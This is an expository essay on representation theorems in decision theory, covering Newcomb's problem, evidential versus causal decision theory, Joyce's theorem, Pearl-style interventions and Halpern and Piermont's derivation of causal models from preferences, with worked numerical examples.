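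Suppose f is a decision conditional on event B, g is a decision conditional on event C, and B and C cannot both happen. The value of doing f if B happens and g if C happens, supposing that one of them does, is then

P(B | B or C)U(f ‖ B) + P(C | B or C)U(g ‖ C).

Here P(B | B or C) is the ordinary conditional probability, the probability of B divided by the probability of "B or C". This formula applies to decisions that combine different parts, the ones Armendt finds unintuitive.

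Fishburn (1973), in *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility*, avoids these combinations by keeping the prospect x the same in both parts:

U(x ‖ B or C) = P(B | B or C)U(x ‖ B) + P(C | B or C)U(x ‖ C).

If a person values swimming at 10 on a sunny holiday, 2 on a cloudy one and 8 on a holiday that may be either, they must think sun is three times as likely as cloud. So we can work out probabilities from utilities, provided that the utilities under different conditions are measured on the same scale.

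To obtain such a scale, Fishburn lets the agent rank lotteries within each condition but never lotteries that mix conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives each condition its own utility function. One of Fishburn's axioms then connects these functions and, together with his continuity axiom, implies the matching condition needed to put two actions on one scale.

Fishburn also requires that for any two incompatible conditions, some prospect is better under the first and some other prospect is better under the second. Suppose swimming is worth 10 in sun and 2 in rain, and selling umbrellas is worth 1 in sun and 5 in rain. A lottery with a one-third chance of swimming and a two-thirds chance of selling umbrellas is worth 4 in either weather. Fishburn uses prospects like this, which are worth the same under both conditions, to put the utilities under each condition on a common scale.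 With a few more technical axioms, the requirement gives unique probabilities and a single utility function on an interval scale. Armendt reports that without the requirement, neither may be unique.

### Acts as propositions

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does without lotteries, as we saw with the mother's treat. "It will rain" and "I will take an umbrella" are both propositions, and the agent has a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the possible consequences of an act A, exactly one of which will occur, then

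V(A) = ΣP(Cᵢ | A)V(A and Cᵢ).

The same formula holds for any proposition, and for any way of dividing it into parts that have positive probability.

The online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework suits an agent who is part of the world they think about. Such an agent can have an opinion about what they will do, and we can leave out anything they consider impossible. Savage's agent assigns no probabilities to their own acts but must rank even absurd ones, such as an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not.

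Two of the axioms concern propositions joined by "or". The averaging axiom requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them. For example, someone who prefers one museum to another ranks "I visit one of the two" between the two visits. The impartiality axiom provides a test of equal probability. Suppose two propositions are equally good, and each is joined by "or" to a third that is better or worse and incompatible with both. If the resulting propositions are equally good, the original two are equally likely. The axiom requires the outcome of this test to be the same whichever third proposition is used.

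The test works only for propositions that are equally good, so it cannot directly compare the probabilities of good and bad weather. Suppose someone planning a picnic thinks that sun, cloud and rain are equally likely, with desirabilities 1, 0 and −1. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + V/2 and divide its desirability by the same factor:

| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
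|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Sun or cloud | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The new numbers obey the laws of probability and the desirability formula, and they rank every proposition in the same order as before. But sun is now three times as probable as rain. The new desirabilities are also not a rescaling of the old ones, because the step from rain to cloud used to equal the step from cloud to sun and is now three times as large as that step. So utilities in this theory do not even have an interval scale.

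The trick works only if the factor 1 + kV is positive for every proposition. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the factor is negative for some proposition unless k is 0, so the probabilities are unique. Another way to make them unique is to ask the agent directly which propositions they think are more likely.

The theory also has trouble with agents who have made up their minds. If I am certain that I will do A, then A is no longer news, and probabilities conditional on the alternatives are undefined because they require dividing by zero. Jeffrey responded by distinguishing the agent's desirabilities before and after the decision. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects that I should still be able to compare two acts I am sure I won't perform, since I may justify A by saying that it is better than B, which is better than C.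 He would replace ordinary conditional probability with a function that is defined even when the condition has probability zero. This gives up part of the advantage that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes, because the agent again has to consider things they have ruled out.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

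Let utility equal money. If we treat the act as news, taking only the opaque box makes it 90% likely that the million is there, and taking both makes it 10% likely. Armendt calculates

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000.

But the agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, whatever they do, then

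U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz calls a preference for X over Y evidential if it rests on the judgement that things are better if X is true than if Y is. He calls it causal if it rests on the judgement that things would be better if X were true than if Y were. Evidential decision theory advises acting on evidential preferences, and causal decision theory advises acting on causal ones.

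The same problem arises without a miraculous predictor. Armendt also discusses a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. He assigns −1,000 to cancer and 2 to the pleasure of a cigarette. With his probabilities, smoking has a desirability of about −738 and refraining about −260, so refraining is much better news. But smoking is better by nearly 2 whether or not a person has the gene. With the gene, smoking has a desirability of about −843 and refraining about −845. Without it, smoking has a desirability of about −153 and refraining about −155.

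According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the most common objection to the causal theory is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone who finds $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that the evidential theory also recommends both boxes if agents reflect on their own beliefs and desires. On his account, those beliefs and desires explain both the choice and the prediction, so an agent who knows them gets no further evidence about the box from the choice. Armendt doubts that this always works, because it requires very strong assumptions.

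We still have to say what causal supposition means. In 1972, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the statement "if I did A, this state would obtain". This works for the boxes, but if I don't toss a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoid such statements by listing everything relevant that the agent cannot influence. If each K is one complete possibility of this kind, and each C is a possible consequence, then

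U(A) = ΣP(K) ΣP(C | A and K)U(A and C and K),

where the outer sum runs over the Ks and the inner one over the Cs. In Newcomb's problem, the Ks are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Someone who is unsure whether exercise prevents illness or merely accompanies good health can include both hypotheses in the Ks.

### Gibbard's conditions on Savage's states

Stalnaker's and Skyrms's formulas start from probabilities and utilities. To construct these from an agent's attitudes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed utilities from preferences, we need a representation theorem for causal decision theory. Allan Gibbard published one in 1984. He used Savage's theorem and added two conditions about what the agent believes:

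- Given any state, the agent is sure which of the things they care about each act would bring about.
- The agent is sure that doing any act would leave the state as it is.

Under these conditions, the expected utility that Savage's axioms give to an act equals its causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" satisfy both conditions. The states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" violate the second, because my act influences which of them holds. If the predictor expects me to take both boxes, the predictor is right if I take both and wrong if I take one. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for these states, Savage's formula would value taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000, as the evidential theory does.

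The theorem no longer relies on preferences alone, because it also requires information about the agent's beliefs. Joyce doesn't object to this, but he does object to Savage's axioms because they require preferences about constant acts, even absurd ones. He also thinks that Savage's theory cannot deal properly with decisions described in limited detail, as all real decisions are.

### Armendt's screening condition

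Armendt's theorem of 1986 starts from Fishburn's theory, and from the idea that an agent can evaluate an act on the supposition that they perform it, or that they don't. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both. The million is then there with probability 0.5, and the acts have these values:

| | No supposition | Supposing I take one box | Supposing I take both |
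|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Take both | 501,000 | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both is better by 1,000 in every column. In each row, the first value is the average of the other two, as Fishburn's formula requires. The evidential theory compares values from different columns. It compares 900,000 for taking one box, supposing that I take one, with 101,000 for taking both, supposing that I take both.

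On Armendt's account, the two theories can disagree only if supposing an act changes its value. Supposing that I take both boxes lowers the value of doing so from 501,000 to 101,000, because it suggests that the opaque box is empty. To calculate an act's causal value, we then need possibilities K that remove this effect. Armendt's condition, which Joyce calls value screening, is

A ‖ K ~ A ‖ (A and K).

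If I suppose that the box is full, taking both is worth 1,001,000, and also supposing that I take both doesn't change that value. "A coin lands heads in Rome" fails the test, because taking both is worth 501,000 if I suppose only that the coin lands heads, but 101,000 if I also suppose that I take both.

Armendt also requires a list of consequences C detailed enough that the agent values A, supposing "A and C and K", as much as the conjunction "A and C and K". If both conditions hold, Fishburn's formula becomes Skyrms's. We can therefore identify suitable Ks from the agent's preferences, without asking what causes what.

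Joyce doubts that value screening captures causation. An agent could agree that the predictor is right 90% of the time but keep the predictor's accuracy fixed when considering a different act. Supposing that they take one box and the predictor is right, this agent thinks taking both would yield only $1,000, because the predictor would still have been right. For them, "right" and "wrong" pass the screening test, and taking one box has an expected value of 900,000, compared with 101,000 for taking both. Their values can still satisfy Fishburn's averaging formula.

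Armendt could reply that this agent believes, in effect, that their choice influences the prediction, and that the theory should reflect that belief. The reply is reasonable, but it means that causation enters the theory through the agent's understanding of "supposing" and not through the condition. Armendt says that screening often results from causal beliefs but need not.

Joyce also objects to Fishburn's requirement that for any two incompatible conditions, some prospect is better under the first than under the second. Suppose the first is that an asteroid destroys all life on Earth within five minutes, and the second is that the world enjoys a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce argues that no act would be better in the first case than in the second. Acts that could offset any good or bad event are called mitigators. Karni's constant-utility bets face the same difficulty when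 no payment can make up for an illness.

Armendt admits the requirement is fairly strong. He suggests reading such axioms as conditions on a larger system of preferences that a rational person's actual preferences should fit into. Joyce accepts this defence for completeness, since someone with no view about two prospects could form a view. He rejects it for mitigators, which seems right, because forming more preferences would not produce an act that outweighs the end of all life.

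### Joyce's theorem

Joyce begins with a preference ranking, in which X ‖ C can be better than Y ‖ D, and a belief ranking, in which X ‖ C can be more likely than Y ‖ D. For example, the agent may think that illness is less likely supposing that they exercise than supposing that they don't. Any available act can serve as C or D.

If the rankings satisfy seven axioms, they determine a supposition function P(X ‖ C), the probability of X supposing C. For each condition C, it satisfies three rules:

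- P(· ‖ C) obeys the laws of probability.
- P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- P(X ‖ C) is at least as high as the unsupposed probability of "X and C".

There is also a value function V and a utility function u such that

V(X ‖ C) = Σ[P(W and X ‖ C)/P(X ‖ C)]u(W),

where the sum runs over atomic propositions W, each of which specifies an act and a state. (The axioms imply that any proposition with positive probability can be divided into less probable ones, so strictly we need an integral.) An act is certain on the supposition that we perform it, so its value is V(A ‖ A) = ΣP(W ‖ A)u(W).

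The supposition function is unique, and V and u are unique up to the choice of a common zero and unit. If the state and the act together determine the outcome, u puts the action–outcome pairs for all actions on a single interval scale.

The first three axioms concern one supposition at a time. Supposing something the agent is already certain of must change nothing, and the agent must be certain of C when supposing C. Within each supposition, beliefs and preferences must also satisfy Joyce's version of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, which adds conditions on comparative belief. As a result, each supposition has unique probabilities and its own interval scale of utility, which the picnic planner's preferences alone could not determine.

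The remaining axioms connect the suppositions. The fourth deals with beliefs. The fifth requires the preference ranking to be complete and transitive, and a full description of act and state to be equally good under every supposition.

Joyce then joins the scales much as we joined those for lying and telling the truth. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are worth 10 and 0 on A's scale, and Y₁ and Y₂ are worth 4 and 2 on B's scale. If X₁ ‖ A is as good as Y₁ ‖ B, and X₂ ‖ A is as good as Y₂ ‖ B, we have to multiply the values on B's scale by 5 and subtract 10, which turns 4 into 10 and 2 into 0.

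For this to work everywhere, values between these points must also match. Fishburn ensures this with lotteries, and Joyce with the agent's beliefs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are incompatible, as are Y₁ and Y₂. Under A, if "X₁ or X₂" is true, there is a 60% chance that X₁ is the true one. Under B, if "Y₁ or Y₂" is true, there is a 50% chance that Y₁ is. On the common scale, "X₁ or X₂" under A is then worth 6 and "Y₁ or Y₂" under B is worth 5, so the agent must prefer "X₁ or X₂" under A. Joyce's seventh axiom, generalised coherence, requires such preferences to agree with the ranking of beliefs.

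Joyce's sixth axiom requires that the ranges of value under any two suppositions overlap, either directly or through a chain of other suppositions. He admits that an expected utility representation could exist without it, but the axiom is less restrictive than it looks. For a critic who ranks every honest answer above every lie, the ranges for the two acts do not overlap. But if the critic thinks there is some chance of either act, we can use their attitudes when they suppose nothing. They can then evaluate news such as "I tell the truth and my friend is glad, or I lie and my friend is hurt", and the values of such news extend into both ranges, linking them as the axiom requires. The critic needs a view about how welcome each piece of news would be, but does not need preferences about coins that choose the act or about mitigators.

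### What the theorem leaves open

Joyce's theorem needs more information than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They also took probabilities as given, but these were frequencies that anyone could check. Joyce takes as given what the agent considers likely on various suppositions, which an observer cannot simply infer from choices. He defends this by arguing that it is a mistake to reduce rational belief to rational desire, and that theorists who try have to make implausibly strong assumptions about preferences. The difficulties with Savage's constant acts and Fishburn's mitigators support his second point. Joyce's theorem gives a good account of how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together, but it is less useful to an observer trying to measure either.

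The theorem also does not favour causal decision theory over evidential decision theory. We get the evidential theory if we add a condition that makes P(X ‖ C) equal to the ordinary conditional probability whenever C has positive probability, and the causal theory if we instead add conditions that make P(X ‖ C) express the agent's causal beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent has P(full ‖ both) = 0.1 and a causal agent has P(full ‖ both) = p. The two agents can satisfy all seven axioms with the same u, although the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both.

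Joyce welcomes this. He thinks the two theories agree about what value is and disagree only about the perspective from which to evaluate acts. He wanted to remove an advantage of the evidential theory, which already had Bolker's theorem as a foundation, and he succeeded. Neither side can now claim that only its theory follows from reasonable axioms, so the two sides have to argue about which way of supposing an act is right for making decisions.

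For some agents, even complete information about both rankings would not reveal which kind of supposition they use. Suppose two people each take only the opaque box. One thinks the choice is merely evidence about the prediction but acts on that evidence. The other believes that the choice somehow influences the earlier prediction. Both can have P(full ‖ one box) = 0.9 and P(full ‖ both) = 0.1, with the same utilities. They can then agree on every comparison that Joyce uses, in which case the theorem assigns them the same P, V and u. The same can be true of the two people who exercise for different reasons.

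Joyce also claims that any reasonable decision theory should be expressible in his form. This is plausible for kinds of supposition but much less so for attitudes to risk. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an online essay, separates the question of what we suppose when we consider an act from the question of how to score the resulting gamble. Joyce leaves the first question open but answers the second with expected utility, because his third axiom requires averaging within each supposition. Someone who thinks Allais's choices are reasonable will reject that axiom, whichever kind of supposition they prefer.

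### Choices and causal preferences

Causal preferences can change while the agent is deciding. Armendt repeats a story from Gibbard and William Harper about a man who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book contains a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. Whether he supposes that he will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, the other city looks safer, so neither remains the better choice once he has chosen it.

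Schwarz uses a similar case to argue that choices need not reveal causal preferences. An agent chooses between A, B and C, and a highly reliable predictor has already predicted which. The choice doesn't influence the prediction. The payoffs are

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

B is causally better than A whenever the probability that the predictor expected C is above 1/11. Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the three predictions. A is then worth 3.2, B 8.8 and C 8.4, so the agent causally prefers B. But as they become inclined to choose B, they come to expect that the predictor foresaw this, and A then looks better, by 11 to 10. If they lean towards C instead, B looks better, by 10 to 9. Only A survives, because an agent who is sure of choosing it,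 and therefore sure that the predictor expected it, finds nothing better. (C ties with A at 5, but we could lower that payoff slightly without affecting the argument.)

Schwarz concludes that a rational agent would choose A, even though they began with a strong causal preference for B. This assumes that deliberating agents keep revising their beliefs about what they will do until they reach a stable choice. A causal decision theorist could insist that the agent should act on their initial beliefs instead. But if Schwarz is right, choices reveal a third kind of preference, neither causal nor evidential.

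This third kind of preference depends on which options are available, because the options affect where deliberation ends. Schwarz notes that Eells and Harper (1991) in effect showed that it violates some popular axioms of decision theory. He does not know whether we could recover an agent's probabilities and utilities from it. An observer who knew the agent's initial probabilities and interpreted the choice of A as a causal preference would wrongly conclude that A was initially worth at least as much as B, although it was worth 5.6 less.

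## Choosing with a causal model of what actions do

Joyce's theorem leaves open what it means to suppose that an agent performs an act. One answer is to specify which things influence which, then calculate what would happen if the agent changed one of them. Utilities are still assigned to outcomes or to action–outcome pairs, and the causal information affects only the probabilities.

### Observing and intervening

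A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so no variable is among its own causes. A full causal model also gives the probabilities of each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes.

A falling barometer is a sign of a storm because the storm makes it fall, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) take this example from the philosopher James Woodward in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents an action like pushing the needle as an intervention, do(a), which sets a variable to the value a from outside the model. In the causal graph, we delete every arrow into that variable and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

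P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o when we observe a, and P(o | do(a)) is its probability when we bring a about. Pearl's example of confusing the two is someone who stops going to the doctor to avoid being diagnosed as ill.

### A gene and a habit

Suppose half of a population carries a gene. Of the carriers, 90% have a habit and 80% become ill. Of the others, 10% have the habit and 20% become ill. The habit does no harm, so the graph has one arrow from the gene to the habit, another from the gene to the illness, and none between the habit and the illness.

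Among people with the habit, 90% carry the gene, and among people without it, 10% do. Therefore

P(ill | habit) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(ill | no habit) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

If we intervene on the habit, we delete the arrow from the gene to the habit. Whether someone has the habit then tells us nothing about their genes, and the probability that they carry the gene stays at one half:

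P(ill | do(habit)) = P(ill | do(no habit)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Now suppose that enjoying the habit adds 1 to a person's utility and illness subtracts 10.

| Expected utility | Habit | No habit |
|---|---|---|
| Using the observed probabilities | 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 | −2.6 |
| Using the probabilities under intervention | 1 − 5 = −4 | −5 |

The same utilities lead to opposite recommendations. Armendt's smoker faced the same conflict, and Skyrms's formula resolves it in the same way if the possibilities K are the presence and absence of the gene. These are the right possibilities because, as the graph shows, the gene links the habit to the illness.

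A person can still learn from evidence before acting. If they infer from a strong craving that they carry the gene with probability 0.9, taking up the habit is worth −6.4 and abstaining −7.4. The habit is better by 1 whatever the probability that they carry the gene.

But the frequencies of habit and illness don't determine the graph. We would observe the same 74% and 26% if the gene didn't exist and the habit caused the illness, and in that case the person should abstain. Data on the gene could help distinguish the two cases. If the gene explains the whole connection, carriers with and without the habit become ill equally often.

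*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision rules by the utility people would get from following them. It proves that choosing by the probabilities under intervention does at least as well, on average, as any rule that always selects the same action. In our example, people who follow the interventional rule all take up the habit and average −4, while those who follow the evidential rule all abstain and average −5. The proof assumes that a rule affects utility only through the action it selects. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the box according to the rule the agent follows.

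### A causal version of the theorem

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues state a "causal von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem", which they credit to Pearl. It concerns an agent who knows the causal model. According to the theorem, the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if

a ≽ b exactly when ΣP(o | do(a))u(o) ≥ ΣP(o | do(b))u(o),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes.

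This rule is clear, but it does not construct the utility function u. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that Pearl takes u as given and regards maximising its expected value as common sense. They add that the original theorem guarantees that u exists. However, that guarantee holds only for an agent who ranks all lotteries over the outcomes, and a finite set of actions supplies only a few of those lotteries.

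Suppose one action leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, and another leads to a middle outcome for certain. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, an agent who prefers the first action shows only that the middle outcome has utility below 0.5. The agent would trade the middle outcome for a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst if the middle outcome's utility were 0.1, but not if it were 0.4. No available action offers that gamble, so the agent's choices can't distinguish these two values. Likewise, someone who takes up the habit shows only that the two outcomes with the habit, ill and well, have a higher average utility than the two without it.

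If we apply the axioms only to the available actions, the theorem is false. Suppose an agent has four actions, which lead to Allais's gambles A, B, C and D, and prefers A to B and D to C. We can extend these preferences to a complete and transitive ranking of the four. Independence and continuity do not restrict the ranking, because the mixtures that would reveal a violation are not among the four actions. Yet no utility function ranks the actions this way by expected utility. We therefore have to assume preferences over all lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. We can then construct u by their method.

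We also have to assume that the agent considers an action a exactly as good as the lottery with probabilities P(o | do(a)). Someone who abstains from the habit because of the 74% figure can satisfy every axiom about lotteries and have the same utilities as someone who takes it up. The two people disagree only about which lottery each action corresponds to.

The original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, so it is compatible with either a causal or an associational interpretation of them. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues argue, however, that the theorem relies on mere associations because it has no causal interpretation.

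### When the agent does not know the causal model

Their second theorem is about an agent who is unsure which causal model is true. If the agent gives model g probability P(g), the value of an action a is

Σu(o)[ΣP_g(o | do(a))P(g)],

where the outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner one over models.

Suppose someone thinks the gene model is right with probability q, and otherwise the habit causes the illness, with the same 74% and 26%. On the gene model, the habit makes no difference to their health. On the other model, it raises the probability of illness by 0.48, which lowers expected utility by 4.8. They should take up the habit if 4.8(1 − q) is less than 1, which means being more than about 79% sure of the gene model.

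This theorem gives a better account of utility because its axioms, adapted from Savage's, supply the missing lotteries. They assume there are "standard events" of every probability, like the results of a perfectly fair spinner. Gambles on these events let us measure utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

The causal part of the theorem comes from an additional axiom that choosing an action amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model. The rest of the proof follows a textbook proof of Savage's theorem, but divides events more finely, according to which causal graph is true and which variable the agent has set. So the theorem assumes that agents should use P(o | do(a)) rather than deriving it from their preferences.

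It also doesn't let us recover how confident the agent is in each model from their choice of actions. Someone who is 80% sure of the gene model thinks they would become ill with probability 0.548 if they took up the habit and 0.452 if they abstained. They make the same choices as someone certain of a single model in which the habit raises the probability of illness from 0.452 to 0.548.

### Is choosing an intervention?

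Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people think of their choices as interventions. This doesn't establish that choices are interventions, and in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) look for assumptions that would justify treating them that way. They start from models that assign each action a probability distribution over outcomes, with no further causal assumptions.

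Identifying an action with an intervention can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a person decides to give up the habit, but carriers of the gene often relapse. The person has set the variable "tries to stop", not the variable "habit", which still depends on the gene. Or suppose they stop by joining a clinic that also improves their diet. The clinic may protect them from the illness, so their probability of illness is no longer P(ill | do(no habit)). We can repair the model in both cases by adding variables, but we need to know what the action changes before we can apply the theorem.

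### Deriving the causal model from preferences

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) start from an agent's preferences over interventions and derive from them the causal model, probabilities and utilities. They published the final version later that year as *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*.

They distinguish exogenous variables, which the model takes as given, from endogenous variables, which follow from equations. The agent may be uncertain about the exogenous variables but can intervene only on the endogenous ones. In their example, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets an interest rate. Every variable is 0 (low) or 1 (high), and

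- inflation = 1 − rate
- employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth)
- rate = previous rate, unless the Fed intervenes.

Growth and the previous rate are exogenous. A high rate always keeps inflation low, but it reduces employment only when growth is low. The Fed's utility is twice employment minus inflation.

| | Growth high | Growth low |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rate high | 2 | 0 |
| Set the rate low | 1 | 1 |

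If the Fed thinks growth is high with probability g, a high rate is worth 2g and a low rate is worth 1. It should therefore set a high rate when g is above one half. It would do better with a conditional action, setting the rate high if growth is high and low otherwise, which is worth 1 + g.

In the theorem, we instead start with how the agent ranks all interventions and conditional interventions, and infer the equations from cases of indifference. Suppose growth and the current rate are both low. If the Fed believes that a high rate would lead to low employment, it is indifferent between only setting the rate high and also holding employment low, because employment would be low either way. It would rather set the rate high and hold employment high, which has a utility of 2 instead of 0. From these preferences, we can infer what the Fed thinks a high rate would do to employment.

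### Halpern and Piermont's axioms

Call a list of the values of all the variables a full description. A full description matters to the agent if they are not indifferent between all the actions they could take when it holds. Besides being complete, the preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- *Cancellation.* Take two equally long lists of actions that, under every full description, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If every action in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last action in the second list is at least as good as its counterpart in the first.
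- *Model uniqueness.* For any values of the exogenous variables, at most one full description matters to the agent.
- *Definiteness.* After any intervention, every other endogenous variable has some value such that also setting it to that value makes no difference to the agent.
- *Centredness.* Setting variables to the values they already have does not change any others.
- *Recursivity.* No variable affects itself, directly or through others.

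Cancellation applies, for example, to two lists of Fed policies. One list contains "high rate if growth is high, otherwise low" and "low rate if growth is high, otherwise high". The other contains "high rate" and "low rate". Whatever growth is, each list has one policy that sets a high rate and one that sets a low rate. So if the Fed likes the first conditional policy at least as much as a high rate, cancellation requires it to like a low rate at least as much as the second conditional policy.

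Cancellation implies transitivity. It also implies that what two plans have in common cannot affect which is better, so Allais's objection applies here too. Model uniqueness means the agent has no doubts about the equations.

Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there are a causal model, a probability p(k) for each combination k of exogenous values, and a utility function u on full descriptions such that

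A ≽ B exactly when Σp(k)u(A, k) ≥ Σp(k)u(B, k).

Here u(A, k) is the utility of the full description that results from action A when the exogenous values are k.

The proof builds on *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021), which studies incompletely described actions such as "raise the minimum wage to $15". To evaluate this action, a policymaker has to imagine what else would change, such as whether businesses would close. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory, the action leads to the "closest" state in which the minimum wage is $15, and the policymaker's preferences determine which state is closest. Halpern and Piermont use the agent's indifferences to order full descriptions by closeness. They then show that an intervention is as good for the agent as setting every endogenous variable to its value in the closest full description that contains the intervention. Finally, they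 convert the closeness ordering into equations.

### Which agents the theorem covers

Because utilities apply to full descriptions, the agent can care about actions as well as their effects. The Fed could dislike high rates in themselves, just as the person in the earlier example enjoys the habit.

But two actions that lead to the same full description must be equally good. A doctor may mind switching off a patient's ventilator even if it is about to fail anyway. If the model contains only the variables "ventilator" and "patient", the theorem cannot represent this doctor's preference, because switching the machine off has the same result as doing nothing. We could add a variable that records whether the doctor switched it off, but then, as with the mother's coin, we have to decide which distinctions the description should include.

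The agent must also rank interventions that they could never carry out. The Fed cannot directly hold employment at a high level, but we need its preferences about doing so to discover what it thinks high employment would cause. Savage's constant acts raised the same difficulty, but here the model at least specifies what the imaginary action is, and the Fed might well have a view about it.

### When the model is unique

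If an agent is indifferent between two effects, we can't tell from their preferences which one they expect. Suppose the interest rate and unemployment are both low, and two officials agree about everything except what a high rate would do. One expects moderate unemployment and the other severe unemployment, but both consider these equally bad. They therefore rank all interventions the same way despite their disagreement.

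To exclude such cases, Halpern and Piermont strengthen definiteness. For every full description that matters to the agent, and every intervention, each other variable must have exactly one value that the agent could also set it to without making a difference. The officials violate this condition because, after they set a high rate, also setting unemployment to either moderate or severe would make no difference to them. The causal model is unique if and only if the condition holds, leaving aside exogenous values that the agent considers impossible.

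Halpern and Piermont's example doesn't quite illustrate this. It has two models, X = U and X = 2U, and an agent who doesn't care whether X is 1 or 2. But the agent is certain that U is 0, so X is 0 in both models. No preference could distinguish the models even if the agent did care whether X was 1 or 2.

A unique causal model does not make the probabilities unique. Full descriptions include growth, so utilities may depend on it. We can then change the probabilities of high and low growth and adjust the utilities to compensate, as with Savage's states. We could rule this out by assuming that the Fed cares only about inflation and employment, but the axioms do not require that.

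The utilities aren't fully determined either. With finitely many variables and values, there are only finitely many different actions to compare, so the comparisons usually restrict the utilities only to ranges. The theorem therefore recovers the agent's causal beliefs much better than it measures the agent's desires.

Schenone's *Causality* (2018) offers a theory closer to Savage's, in which axioms on preferences are equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph. The graph's arrows point from cause to effect and match the patterns of independence in the agent's beliefs. Halpern and Piermont's equations are more detailed than a graph because they specify what each cause does as well as which causes there are. Their agent also gets utility directly from the results of interventions, whereas Schenone keeps Savage's separation between states and outcomes.

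These theories describe people only if people's causal beliefs are consistent with one another. According to the survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), Ambuehl and Huang tested this in 2025 by asking participants for the probabilities that would result from every intervention on a set of variables. Causal graphs left a substantial portion of the answers unexplained. According to the same survey, a person's judgements about direct, indirect and total effects can contradict each other even when each looks reasonable on its own.

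### Beliefs about several causal models

Agents are often unsure which equations are true. In the published version of their paper, Halpern and Piermont represent this with an additional exogenous variable that works as a switch. If the Fed doubts that interest rates affect inflation, we can write

inflation = 1 − rate × switch.

A high rate lowers inflation when the switch is 1, but the rate has no effect when the switch is 0. The Fed's doubt about the equation becomes doubt about the value of the switch. Halpern and Piermont conjecture that they could allow for such doubts directly by dropping model uniqueness, but they have not proved it.

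In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents who assign probabilities to several causal models and revise them after seeing the results of their interventions. Suppose someone gives equal probability to the gene model and to the model in which the habit causes the illness. They abstain and become ill. Illness after abstaining has probability 0.5 under the gene model and 0.26 under the other, so the probability of the gene model rises to 0.5/0.76, or about 0.66. They should still abstain, because they need to be at least 79% sure of the gene model before taking up the habit.

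Sometimes an agent observes something that none of their models allows. In one of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, many escape, and the governor has to find a new explanation for the growing number of snakes. By contrast, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip the ritual, so they never see evidence against their belief. Even a perfect reconstruction of the tribe's causal model from its choices would therefore be a false model of the world.

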